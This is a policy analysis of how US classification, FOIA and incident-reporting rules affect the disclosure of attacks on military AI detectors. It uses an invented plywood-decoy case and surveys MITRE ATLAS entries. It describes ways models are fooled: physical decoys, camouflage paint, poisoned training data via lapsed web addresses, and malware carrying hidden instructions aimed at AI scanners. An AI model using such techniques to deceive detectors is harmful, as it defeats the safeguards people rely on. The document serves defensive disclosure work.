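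Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which has nine exemptions. The first covers classified information, the third covers information that another statute protects, and the fourth covers trade secrets. The Defense Department has used the third to withhold information about AI. The Intercept's *Department of Defense Project Maven FOIA Determination* (2019) reproduces a December 2018 decision by Lisa Hershman, then the department's acting chief management officer. She exempted Maven's training data, labelling procedures, test and evaluation, retraining, "relative weaknesses" and performance metrics under a law on critical infrastructure security information. She reasoned that an adversary could use the information to identify vulnerabilities and disrupt operations. She acknowledged that release would have some public value but judged the risk greater.

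The decision covered almost everything an outside engineer would need to understand a failure, whether or not any of it was classified. A record that no exemption covers when the request arrives may still be withheld. If the government has never officially released it, officials can classify it then, provided that it meets the ordinary test for classification and a senior official takes part in classifying it.

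### Where the report goes

The unit's first account is an operations report with the time, place, weapon and result. American units in combat usually send these reports over a Secret-level network, whatever the content. Taking even an unclassified paragraph off that network requires a review.

Intelligence staff read the report to learn about the enemy. They want to know who builds the plywood launchers and whether the enemy realises that the launchers work, so they add satellite images and intercepts. Each addition comes with its own classification marking. U.S. Central Command forbids its staff to change the markings on another agency's information, so they can't lower the classification of that agency's intercepts even if they think it is too high.

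Lessons-learned staff want advice for other units. The Joint Lessons Learned Information System, a database for all the services, might receive an entry advising crews to approach from a low angle or wait to see whether a launcher moves. That is useful to a pilot but of little use to an engineer.

The programme office, which buys and maintains the drone, needs the original video, the detector's confidence scores and the software version. It can order a fix, and it knows which of the vendor's engineers have clearances. Classification rules govern who may see the report, but they don't require anyone to send it to the programme office. The Ukrainians who complained that reaching the makers of jammed American weapons was slow and bureaucratic described a similar gap between two countries.

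### Whether a deceived model is a cyber incident

A duty to report would help close the gap, and the Defense Department imposes one for some attacks. Its cybersecurity clause for contractors has long defined a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises an information system, or that harms or could harm the system or its data. Contractors have had 72 hours to report one. For the department's own networks, a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual sorts incidents into categories such as intrusion, denial of service and malicious code. Radio interference has a separate reporting programme, so a unit with a jammed drone knows where to report it.

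The plywood launcher fits none of these. It uses no network, gives nobody access and installs no code, and the drone's computer runs as its engineers intended. On a plain reading of the definitions, the 12 wasted strikes are not reportable cyber incidents. The unit could file an equipment deficiency report, but that procedure is better suited to faults like a cracked rotor than to a model that relies too heavily on an object's outline.

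When a model learns something false from poisoned training data, the duty to report depends on how the false data got there. If an intruder breaks into a server and alters the images, the intrusion is reportable. If the enemy leaves decoys in the open until analysts label them as real, the images are just as misleading, but there has been no intrusion. The lapsed web addresses that researchers found in popular datasets are a harder case, because the bad content arrives over a network but the developer downloads it voluntarily.

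*Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June 2026 policy that re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for such systems, and reset incident reporting for them. In US law, national security systems include computers that are an integral part of a weapon, so the policy would cover the drone's computer. But the policy does not define an incident, so the older definitions are still the best available guide to the plywood case. Implementing rules could still widen those definitions.

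### The invented report, fact by fact

Suppose the finished report has five elements and most of the errors came at dusk. The markings below are informed guesses, and a real programme's guide might differ. The department does not release even its unclassified guides to the public.

| Fact in the report | Probable marking | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy used plywood launchers | Unclassified or CUI | The enemy knows, and anyone nearby can see them |
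| 12 of 40 strikes hit plywood, 10 of the 12 at dusk | Secret | Weapons and operations; vulnerabilities of a system |
| An intercepted call in which an enemy officer discusses the wasted drones | Secret or Top Secret | Intelligence sources and methods |
| The detector's version and training data | CUI with a distribution statement; Secret if the images came from classified sensors | Technical data; contractor's property |
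| The fix | Secret at first, then CUI | Would show the enemy how to defeat the new version |

The enemy's use of decoys is the detail with the least reason to be classified. According to the Department of Defense manual, intelligence that reveals only a conventional source or method normally needs no classification. A list of the decoys the unit has recognised as fake is more sensitive, because it would show the enemy which ones still work.

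With only 40 strikes, an observed error rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent. This rate is the share of strikes wasted. To estimate the chance that a plywood launcher fools the detector, the unit would also need to know how many decoys the drones passed over and ignored. If they ignored 48, the detector was wrong about 12 decoys in 60, or 20 per cent. If they ignored none, it was wrong about all 12 decoys it saw.

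A breakdown of the detector's errors by viewing conditions would help an enemy more than the overall error rate. If 15 of the 40 strikes took place at dusk and 25 in daylight, and the detector was wrong in 10 of the dusk strikes (67 per cent) but only 2 of the daylight ones (8 per cent), the enemy would learn to put the plywood out at dusk. An official who looked at this report alone might reasonably mark the overall rate Confidential and the breakdown Secret, since the order favours the lower level when there is doubt. A guide with a single line for false detections gives both the same marking.

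The intercepted call adds little for an engineer, who can see the plywood on the video. It matters to intelligence staff because it shows that the enemy knows the trick is working. The call is strictly protected because disclosure could lead the enemy to stop using that phone. If an ally intercepted the call, passing it to a third country may also need that ally's consent.

Where the officer puts the call affects the whole document. Each paragraph has its own marking, but the top of the page shows the highest level inside, so a Top Secret call in the body makes the whole report Top Secret. The report also takes the longest declassification period of any of its sources. If the classified part is small, the White House order tells writers to put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable. This at least keeps the call apart from the rest, and analysts can write a tearline version without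 it.

A version number reveals almost nothing alone, but the compilation rule applies once it is combined with the error rate. Training data would probably stay out of public hands anyway, as Maven's did. Classification is less clear if the detector is an unmodified commercial model. Under the Department of Defense manual, officials can't classify an unmodified commercial hardware item, though they may classify the fact that a particular weapon uses it. If the same logic extends to software, the model would stay unclassified, but its presence in the drone might be Secret.

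Anyone who works in machine learning would guess that the vendor fixed the detector by retraining it on pictures of plywood launchers. If the new version also checks whether a launcher's engine cools at a realistic rate, an enemy who learned this could put a heater inside the plywood. Under the manual, officials consider whether such counter-countermeasures are obvious or unknown to outsiders, so only the engine check is a strong candidate for classification. The official could set the check to be declassified when that version leaves service. If the official can't settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, by which time a detector retrained every month would have been replaced about 120 times.

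## Over-classification and whether secrecy protects anything here

Over-classification means classifying information that does not meet the legal test, or classifying it at a higher level or for longer than the test justifies. The test depends on what damage an official can reasonably expect from disclosure, so two honest officials can disagree about the same page. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 commentary from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, gives the example of the State Department approving a document for release and the CIA insisting that it stay secret. To measure how common over-classification is, a researcher must therefore get access to the documents, judge them again, and show that the second judgement is better.

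### What auditors have counted

The 9/11 Commission concluded that over-classification and poor information sharing contributed to the government's failure to prevent the 2001 attacks. Nextgov's *Pentagon IG slaps 'FOUO' stamp on over-classification memo* (2012) traces the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 to that conclusion. The Act required inspectors general, the departments' internal auditors, to carry out evaluations in fiscal 2013 and 2016, but did not ask them to estimate how often information was misclassified. According to The Black Vault (2016), which publishes released government records, they had to check whether staff followed the classification rules and identify practices that might cause persistent misclassification.

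Inspector general reviews of over-classification mostly counted paperwork mistakes. The Justice Department's inspector general sampled 141 documents and found 357 marking errors, many in the lines that identify who classified a document and from what source, as Courthouse News reported. Such errors don't show that the classified information was harmless. The Federation of American Scientists, in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, called the Defense Department's review superficial because it mainly examined how staff classified documents rather than whether they should have. The department's inspector general also had no accepted definition of over-classification.

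The closest figures to a measured rate of over-classification date from 2006. For *Managing Sensitive Information*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed 111 classified documents from five offices under the secretary of defense. It questioned the classification decisions in 29 of them (26 per cent), according to the Federation of American Scientists. A questioned decision is not always wrong, and five Pentagon offices are a poor guide to a drone unit. The same year, ISOO audited decisions to keep records at the National Archives classified. *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) reports that trained classifiers with the latest guides were clearly right only 64 per cent of the time. The remaining 36 per cent includes doubtful cases, so it is an upper limit on their error rate.

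The Information Security Oversight Office's newer figures are again mostly about markings. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes inspections of five agencies, in which staff reviewed 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common fault was a missing source list. Four of the five agencies mainly used classified information that other agencies had produced.

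Senior officials say over-classification is a serious problem. Feinberg, in his October 2026 memo on the classification pilot, blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that keep data from other offices. Two months earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for ideas on a new system, citing the current system's high error rates and frequent over-classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) gives no figures for these claims, and an office that wants a new system has a reason to describe the old one harshly. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists over-classification among the board's priorities but does not measure it. The board, which advises the president, is still pressing for the release of seventeen 9/11 Commission interview transcripts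 that remain classified against the Commission's wishes.

Officials have estimated that half or more of all classified information need not be classified. These estimates are opinions not based on a sample, though some come from people who read a great deal of classified material.

No published study appears to measure over-classification of AI incidents. Such a study would be difficult because a researcher would need a clearance and a list of incidents to sample from. That list may not exist even inside the Defense Department, because an event such as a decoy fooling a detector doesn't fit the definitions of a reportable cyber incident. The case that these reports are over-classified therefore has to rest on the incentives of the people who classify them and on what an enemy would learn from each fact.

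### Why officials mark too much

The White House order allows sanctions against an employee who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classifies information in breach of the rules, as it does for unauthorised disclosure. In practice, disclosure carries far more risk than over-classification. The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Πεντάγωνο*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that the Trump administration has given some staff polygraph tests, subpoenaed journalists, and searched one Post reporter's home and seized her devices. The closest equivalent for needless secrecy is inspection by ISOO, which covered five agencies in a year. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and paying staff who successfully challenge a marking. Both measures would change little if officials already had reason to fear over-classifying.

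The government also counts failures to protect classified information much more carefully than it counts over-classification. The agency that supervises security at defence contractors documented 815 violations, according to ExecutiveGov's account of a GAO report. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the agency carries out less than 40 per cent of its required inspections, so there may be more. An engineer who puts a Secret error rate in an ordinary email has committed a violation that can be counted, while one who marks a fact from Telegram as Secret has probably caused no trouble for anyone in the office.

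Classification guides then carry one cautious decision into many documents. The last government-wide figures, for fiscal 2017, show 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original. ISOO stopped publishing the counts because agencies' data were so poor. Even good counts would have measured how often agencies classified information, not how often they did so wrongly, as Aftergood (2006), a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out.

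Someone writing a classification guide for a new drone has an obvious reason to start from the guide for an older missile. The missile's miss distance depends on hardware that may stay in service for decades, so it can be worth keeping secret for that long, but the drone's false detections depend on a model that engineers may replace next month. If the drafter copies the missile guide's line without its reasons, nobody will notice this difference. In fiscal 2024 ISOO assessed nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA and found eight deficient in some way. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. A wider review, which the Federation of American Scientists (2018) described, led agencies to cancel 221 of 2,865 guides, about 8 per cent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite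 imagery, went beyond the federal regulation and began to require a written justification for each original classification decision, with a description of the expected damage.

The work of review also favours secrecy. To release one paragraph about plywood launchers, an officer has to find reviewers who know the drone, the operation and any intelligence in the report. Leaving the paragraph Secret takes no work. Those who would gain from its release, such as a university laboratory, have no part in the decision and may not know that the paragraph exists. The department already has about 140 million pages of paper awaiting review. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that agencies spend a sum equal to 10 per cent of their classification costs on declassification. That would be at least $1.8 billion a year, based on ISOO's estimate that classification costs more than $18.39 billion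 a year (infoDOCKET, 2018).

Lowering a marking to CUI may not give outsiders much more access. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wants Congress to let the secretary withhold CUI from requests under those laws. Officials currently need some other exemption to refuse such requests.

None of this proves that a given report is over-classified, since an official with bad incentives can still be right. Whether secrecy protects anything in the case of an observed attack depends on an argument with three premises:

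1. The attacker already knows the technique.
2. Others could defend themselves if they knew it too.
3. A government can describe the technique without revealing how well it worked.

If all three hold, classifying the technique keeps it from people who could use it for defence and hides nothing from the attacker.

### What the attacker already knows

The first premise is true almost by definition, because an army that builds plywood launchers knows that it built them. But it may not know whether they worked. Armies put a lot of effort into damage assessment, which means finding out what their own attacks achieved, and an official confirmation would give them that information without the effort.

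How much a confirmation would reveal depends on the method of attack. A decoy that works gets blown up, so the enemy can count the wreckage. In the invented case, 12 of 40 drone strikes hit plywood, 10 of them at dusk. An enemy that knew which weapon had made each strike could work out both figures from its own losses. They are therefore weaker secrets than a classification guide is likely to imply, at least against an enemy that keeps good records. The enemy still could not tell whether the detector or a person had chosen the plywood, or how many drones had a decoy in view and flew on.

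Paint is different because the Russians can't tell from a striped truck's safe arrival whether the stripes confused a drone or no drone saw the truck. Suppose that plain trucks are lost on 10 per cent of trips and that stripes cut this to 7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the Russians would need records of about 1,350 trips by striped trucks and as many by plain ones, on comparable roads. If stripes halved the losses, they would need about 430 trips of each kind. A Ukrainian official could settle the question for them by confirming that the drones lose track of striped trucks. On this view, Brave1's refusal to discuss specifics makes good sense.

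Attackers who poison training data know less than other attackers about whether their attack worked. One who plants decoys for analysts to mislabel sees neither the labels nor the model. One who buys a lapsed web address and serves false images from it may learn from the server's logs that somebody downloaded them, but not whether anyone trained a model on them. Confirming that the poisoning worked would therefore help these attackers a great deal.

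Confirming a deception also tells the enemy that it has been detected, which is why the Department of Defense manual protects intelligence reports on deception. If a detector has been retrained to ignore plywood decoys, the United States would want the enemy to keep building them. This is a good reason to delay publishing a report but a weak one for withholding it indefinitely, because the enemy will sooner or later notice that its decoys aren't being attacked.

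The attacker already knows its own technique, so describing the plywood does no damage. Disclosure does damage when it confirms a result or shows that the trick was noticed, and an official can properly claim to be protecting only those facts.

### Whether others could defend themselves

The main evidence that secrecy does harm comes from intelligence sharing. ISOO told the president, as quoted by Federal News Network, that too much classification "impedes the proper sharing of information necessary to respond to security threats". The DHS Office of Inspector General (2013) similarly said that the Department of Homeland Security can share more with states and private companies when it classifies intelligence properly. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that over-classified information may not reach coalition partners who need it.

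This evidence supports sharing reports with more officials and partners more directly than publishing them. Courthouse News notes that the 2010 Act mentions public access in passing but mostly calls for more communication between agencies. A public description would still help a company that builds recognition models under an unclassified contract and an army with no intelligence agreement with the United States, though nobody has measured how much.

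The main objection to publishing these methods is that other countries and armed groups can read the catalog too, including groups that have never thought of copying a launcher in plywood. Publishing adds little risk when the method is visible. Photographs of the tyres on aircraft at Engels-2 were public a year before Moore mentioned them. The risk is larger for a pattern computed to fool a particular type of model, because it can pass for ordinary camouflage, and an American report might be the only public sign that it exists.

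Copying an attack can also be quicker than fixing the weakness it exploits. A carpenter can build a plywood launcher in a day, while a developer has to collect images, retrain the model and test it before releasing a new version. Publication could therefore help attackers before it helps defenders, even if defenders gain more in the end. But at least one enemy is already using the technique, and that enemy's other potential victims are exposed whether or not a third country learns of it.

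Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, discusses a similar trade-off over cyber attacks. Under an order signed in June 2026, US agencies will use a classified benchmark to decide which AI models have advanced hacking abilities. She accepts that this secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But it will also keep that information from many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure.

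### Separating the technique from the result

A public description of the invented attack could read, "An armed force placed plywood copies of missile launchers in view of drones that carry onboard detectors." It contains no error rate, place, date, drone type or software version.

Even an entry this bare is useful to defenders. A tester choosing attacks for an exercise needs to know which ones enemies really use, and the entry supplies this. It omits how often the plywood worked and in what light, but the tester can find out much of this by building some plywood launchers and measuring how badly their own model does at noon and at dusk. The American figures would be a poor substitute for those tests because they describe another detector with different training data. The description is much less useful when the result depends on a detail that is hard to guess, such as a coating that looks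 ordinary to the eye but not to an infrared sensor.

The objection is that facts can reveal more when combined, as the compilation rule recognises. If only one type of American drone with an onboard detector is flying in the region, the sentence about plywood is enough to identify the drone. A contract notice asking for images of launchers would then suggest when the fix was under way. A reviewer can reduce the risk by leaving out the region, publishing the entry with entries from other conflicts, or holding it until that version of the model has left service, which could be a short wait with monthly retraining.

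If a government publishes only the attacks that failed, the enemy can infer that an unpublished attack probably succeeded, and so gets its damage assessment anyway. To keep results secret, a government has to choose what to publish without regard to whether the attacks worked, and describe techniques that succeeded as well as ones that failed. MITRE's "Realized" rating suits this because it records use rather than success.

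### Which facts remain properly secret

After President Trump said that one of his appointees could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official said careless declassification could expose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and cause deaths, according to *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Telling an enemy about its own plywood decoys would rarely cause any of these harms, but revealing how the Americans discovered them, or which drones the decoys still fool, could cause all three.

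| Fact about an observed attack | Whether the attacker knows it | What secrecy protects |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used the technique | Yes | Usually nothing; for a time, the fact that the other side has noticed |
| A decoy drew a strike | Usually, from the wreckage | Little |
| Paint or poisoned data deceived a model | Seldom | The damage assessment, while a vulnerable version is in use |
| A model, rather than a person, made the error | Seldom | Knowledge of what the next decoy has to imitate |
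| The techniques that the model now recognises, and how | No | The fix, until that version leaves service |
| An intercept or an ally's report revealed the attack | No | The source, possibly for many years |

There is usually the least reason to keep the technique secret, but there are exceptions. If the only evidence of a poisoned dataset came from a spy in the enemy's laboratory, describing the technique could expose the spy, so the whole account should be secret. An official who claims such an exception should be able to name the source or fix that disclosure would put at risk. "It concerns a vulnerability of a weapon" is not enough, because that is true of every report in which a weapon was fooled.

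## From a classified report to a public catalog entry

The Secret report on the plywood launchers contains one fact that hardly needs to be secret, which is that the enemy used them. Before MITRE can put that fact in ATLAS, someone has to separate it from the rest of the report, and someone with authority has to approve its release. To separate such facts under US practice, an official can declassify information, an analyst can write a shorter version for readers without the clearance, or an agency can publish a document and put the secret part in an annex.

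### Declassification and release

Under the White House order, information should lose its classification as soon as it no longer meets the test. The official who classified it can declassify it while still in the job, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power. The officer who marked the plywood report by following a guide cannot declassify it. In exceptional cases, an official may also declassify information that still meets the test if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. Someone could make that argument for a weakness that endangers other countries' soldiers, but the order doesn't explain how to weigh the two interests or require anyone to start the process.

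Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document, but the request has to describe the document well enough for staff to find it. The agency normally has a year to decide, and the requester can appeal a refusal, eventually to the government's declassification panel. Historians make good use of this procedure because archives leave a slip in the folder where staff have removed a document. A drone manufacturer has no such clue, because nobody outside the department knows that a report on plywood exists.

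The other possibility is to wait for declassification, and how long that takes depends on how the officer put the report together. Suppose the error rates can be declassified when that version of the detector leaves service in 2027, but the body of the report includes an ally's intercept with a 25-year period. The document then stays classified until 2051, since the longest period applies. Staff would still have to review the declassified report before release.

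The sentence that a catalog needs may not require declassification. "The enemy used plywood launchers" was probably unclassified or CUI from the start, and appears in a Secret document because of the facts around it. It still needs a release decision. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review examines material that Defense Department staff and contractors want to publish, and can clear it, ask for changes or refuse. Its reviewers look for controlled technical data as well as classified facts, so they can decline to clear a sentence that isn't classified. The office reviews only what people submit and doesn't search combat reports for publishable sentences.

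### Tearlines

A tearline is a version of an intelligence report that leaves out the most sensitive material so that more people can read it. The name comes from paper reports, in which the part below a printed line could go to readers who weren't allowed to see the part above. The Director of National Intelligence set the current rules in Intelligence Community Directive 209 in September 2012. Under the directive, a tearline gives the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details, and agencies are to write it for as many readers as they can while protecting those secrets.

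"Widest" seldom means the public, since many tearlines are still classified, but at a lower level or with fewer restrictions. An analyst might write the plywood report in versions like these.

| Version | Readers | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, Secret or higher | Cleared American staff with a need to know | 12 of 40 strikes hit plywood launchers, 10 of the 12 at dusk; an intercepted call shows that the enemy knows |
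| Tearline marked CUI | Other units, and contractors who build detectors | Enemy forces are placing plywood copies of missile launchers in the open. Look for movement or engine heat before striking |
| Public text | Anyone | An armed force placed plywood copies of missile launchers in view of drones that carry onboard detectors |

The method suits some secrets better than others. In most intelligence reporting the sensitive part is the source, and the substance can be shared once the analyst has removed every trace of who supplied it. A warning that a group plans to attack a port is just as useful to the harbour master without the informant's name. The plywood case is nearly the reverse. The main source is the drone's own camera, which the enemy knows about, and the sensitive part is how often the detector failed and when. A tearline can easily remove the intercept. It can also remove the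 error rate, but then the engineer loses the most useful number in the report.

The directive also covers only intelligence agencies, which leaves out two of the offices that know most about a deceived model. A unit's operations report isn't an intelligence product, and neither is the programme office's analysis of why the detector went wrong. If a tearline is written, the writer will probably be an analyst who studies the enemy and has much more reason to mention the plywood than the training data.

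### Public texts with a secret part

An annex holds material left out of a public document, whereas a tearline rewrites a report for another reader. The public document often shows where the material is missing.

The Pentagon's operational test office divides its findings between public and restricted reports every year. US law requires its director to report to Congress on the tests of major weapons, and to supply an unclassified version if the report is classified. For fiscal 2021 the office added an edition containing controlled unclassified information (CUI), which went to Congress and the department but not to the public. The public edition generally covers what a system is for, which tests took place, whether they were adequate and what the office recommends. Hit rates, weaknesses and the results of cyber tests tend to appear in the controlled edition or in separate classified reports.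 A public entry on the invented drone might record that testers flew it against decoys, but refer readers elsewhere to learn whether its detector could tell them from launchers. The office may also have fewer findings to report in future, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to fewer than 50 people in May 2025.

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, shows the same division. The public text directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to build, within 120 days, a capability for classified testing of how much AI models could help with cyber attacks. It describes the classified annex only as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and gives no example of what an adversary has done. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the memorandum. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told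 agencies to review everything done under it. Neither step by itself cancelled the memorandum, but it is safer to read it as evidence of what one administration chose to make public than as current instructions.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that Hickok discussed, is public, but its hacking benchmark is classified. The test office usually withholds scores on tests whose general nature is known. Here, outsiders can't see the questions either. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test, and it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the benchmark measures what it should.

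A government could report an attack on a deployed model the same way, with a short public statement and a classified annex containing the error rates, the video and the intercept. The public statement would have to include the information a catalog needs.

### What an ATLAS case study contains

MITRE distributes ATLAS as a data file, so anyone can see how it records a case. Each case study has a name, a description, a type, an actor, a target, a list of references and a date marked as precise to the day, month or year. Incidents normally also have a reporter, whoever brought the case to light. The case study then lists the attacker's steps.

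MITRE classes each entry as an exercise or an incident, but the border between the two isn't sharp. In 2020, outside researchers got into a private code repository of the face-recognition company Clearview AI and found the keys to 70,000 video samples. MITRE classes this as an incident. In a 2026 demonstration, a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant that only displayed a warning. MITRE classes this as an exercise, although 16 real users downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours. The Marines' game with the cardboard box would count as an exercise, and the plywood launchers as an incident.

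Of the first 64 case studies in the July 2026 release, 46 are exercises and 18 are incidents. The incidents are a better guide than any written policy to how much a reporter can leave out.

- In nine, the actor is unknown.
- In three, the date is only a year.
- One has no references, and another has no reporter.
- In one, the target is just a "Commercial ML Phishing Webpage Detector".

The last of these is the catalog's closest model for the plywood report. In December 2022 a security company's research group found fake login pages in the logs of a commercial detector. The attackers had made simple changes to the logos of well-known brands. The altered logos got past the part of the system that looks for imitated brands, but other parts caught the pages. MITRE's entry omits the product's name and the number of pages but includes the result, which is the detail a military reporter would be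 least willing to supply.

MITRE also accepts failed attacks into ATLAS. One entry describes malware with a hidden instruction meant to make AI-based scanners report it as harmless, but the researchers who found it couldn't get the instruction to work on the models they tried. Another describes malicious code that reached an Amazon programming tool but didn't run because of a syntax error. A government that wants to hide its results by publishing both successes and failures could therefore use ATLAS, which already includes both.

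For the nine most recent of the 18 incidents, the median delay between event and entry is between six and seven months, and the delays range from about five weeks to nearly three years. MITRE can be much faster when researchers publish their own findings. In February 2026 it added four case studies about the AI assistant OpenClaw on a single day, three days after the latest demonstration. If officials held back the plywood sentence until the deceived version of the detector had left service, the delay would not be unusual.

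Of the 17 incidents with a named reporter, 16 name a company or a software project. The exception is CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. In mid-2025 it reported LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its own commands on infected computers, and attributed it to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. CERT-UA published the report on its website, journalists and a security company wrote about it, and MITRE added an entry in December 2025 that cites all of these. US prosecutors inadvertently contributed to the entry on the man with the wigs, which draws on Justice Department press releases about his indictment and sentence, as well as journalism and documents from the identity-checking company.

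### The incident-sharing initiative

Companies often don't want customers to know they have been attacked, so MITRE runs a second channel alongside the public catalog. It announced the AI Incident Sharing initiative on 2 October 2024, after working on it with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or an accident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives protected and anonymised data on incidents in working AI systems.

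*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that MITRE regards as useful: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim noticed the attack. The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format that security teams use to exchange threat data between computers. STIX lets a sender attach handling restrictions to a whole report or to single fields. In principle, one report of the plywood case could carry an open description and a restricted error rate.

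The channel is restricted but unclassified, which limits what a military unit may put into it. Staff can't lawfully enter a Secret error rate on a public website, however carefully MITRE protects the data afterwards. CUI is a harder case. If the trusted community resembles the project's corporate contributors, which include Fujitsu, National Australia Bank and Singapore's Ensign InfoSecurity, export-control law could bar an American officer from sending it technical data about a weapon without a licence.

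The launch announcement and MITRE's later accounts of the project do not explain what happens if someone offers a classified report, or mention a restricted edition of ATLAS. MITRE evidently expects some official reports, since Colter and colleagues place the initiative "at the intersection of the industry, government, and extended community". It could easily receive a secret one by another route, because it runs a research centre for the Defense Department and many of its staff hold clearances. But a cleared employee who read the plywood report could not copy anything from it into ATLAS without the department's approval. Even MITRE's blog posts about the project carry a document number and a note that they have been approved for public release.

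A restricted edition may exist without MITRE's involvement. The data file is free to download, and a cleared office could load it onto a Secret network, add its own cases and use the same technique names. That would help the office's testers but not the company with an unclassified contract, except that the company and the office could discuss a technique by the same name.

Anonymity also protects an army less well than a bank. "A large bank" could describe hundreds of institutions, but very few armed forces fly drones with onboard detectors against an enemy that has missile launchers, so a reader who follows the news could probably name the victim from the description alone. MITRE compares the initiative with the aviation database it runs for sharing safety data. That comparison works for companies, which mostly want to avoid embarrassment. It fits armies less well because, unlike airlines,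 they have adversaries who could read the reports to learn how to cause the next failure.

The number of reports that pass through the channel is not public. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, set four aims for the year, including faster incident sharing and gathering evidence from real attacks for ATLAS. A year later Cunningham and Dotter reported new submission procedures and a first "Rapid Response Report", a quick analysis of an emerging incident, but gave no figure for incident reports received.

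### No military targets so far

None of the first 64 case studies has a military AI system as its target. The closest is LAMEHUG, whose listed target is "Ukraine's security and defense sector", but there the attackers used AI against ordinary computers. The targets of the other 63 include chatbots, malware scanners, coding assistants, face-recognition services and public datasets.

Classification can't be the only reason attacks on military AI are missing from MITRE's catalog. The Marines' test is missing even though it has been public since February 2023, with a named programme and a clear result, so nobody would need to declassify anything to write the entry. The striped trucks are also missing. They are a weaker candidate because no one has shown that the paint affected a model, but MITRE has accepted attempts without proven effects before.

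These gaps more likely come from who contributes. The companies in MITRE's project have concentrated on the kinds of AI they use themselves, and someone who studies camouflage in Ukraine has probably never thought of submitting a case to a cyber security catalog. A university group could fix this part of the problem in a few weeks by writing up the publicly reported military cases for ATLAS. A classified office could then model its own entries on these.

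### The plywood case as an entry

The table compares a hypothetical case, in which the department clears only the one public sentence, with the Marines' test, which an outsider could submit today.

| Field | Marines and the detector | Plywood launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Evasion of a person detector by US Marines | Plywood decoys against detectors on drones |
| Type | Exercise | Incident |
| Description | What the eight Marines did, from the DARPA official's account | The one cleared sentence |
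| Actor | Eight US Marines | "An armed force" |
| Target | The detector in DARPA's Squad X programme | "Drones that carry onboard detectors" |
| Date | Uncertain; the book appeared in 2023 | A year, at most |
| Reporter | Not needed for an exercise | Empty |
| References | The book and articles about it | Empty |
| First steps | Walked in front of the system for six days and learned what it expected | Empty |
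| Middle steps | Somersaulted, hid under a box, held up a tree | Built copies and put them in view of the drones |
| Outcome | The system detected none of the eight | Empty |

Several fields in the plywood entry have little or no information, but MITRE has accepted each kind of gap before. Officials left out the outcome on purpose. The attack's first steps are also blank, so a reader can't tell whether the enemy knew it was facing a model or simply revived an old trick. MITRE could omit those steps, since the technique, a physical countermeasure that evades a model, is clear without them.

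The empty reporter and references fields are more serious. All 18 incidents have at least one of the two filled in, so a reader always knows who says the event happened. With both blank, the plywood entry would be an anonymous claim about an unnamed army. MITRE would have no way to check it, and a careful tester would have no reason to believe it over the many unsupported claims on Telegram. The entry would also barely change the technique's standing, because ATLAS already rates evasion as "Realized", so its value lies in the assurance that someone with access to the facts has seen this happen in war.

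Naming the Defense Department as the reporter would supply that assurance, but it would also suggest whose drones had encountered the plywood. The department could weaken that inference by reporting on several conflicts at once. For example, it could publish an annual list, in no particular order, of twenty deceptions that American forces or their partners had observed, whether successful or not. MITRE could then cite an official source for each, but an enemy couldn't be sure which entries came from American drones. The list would have to be long, because two entries from a year with one war would reveal whose drones were involved.

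Governments have published official accounts in this way before. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into the networks of American utilities and transport companies. It described the intruders' methods step by step and matched them to ATT&CK techniques, but it did not name the victims. Much of the evidence came from private companies, and other companies needed the information to search their own networks. Those two pressures to publish are absent when a military drone is attacked, because the department owns the drone and the video and has most of the reasons for wanting a fix.

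### The planned information-sharing centre

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate" through existing channels for cyber vulnerabilities. Both conditions limit the plan's effect on military reports. An official who classifies an error rate has already concluded that sharing it is not appropriate. The existing channels were built for flaws in code, and a report that a detector mistook plywood for a launcher is unlikely to enter them because the mistake doesn't count as a cyber incident.

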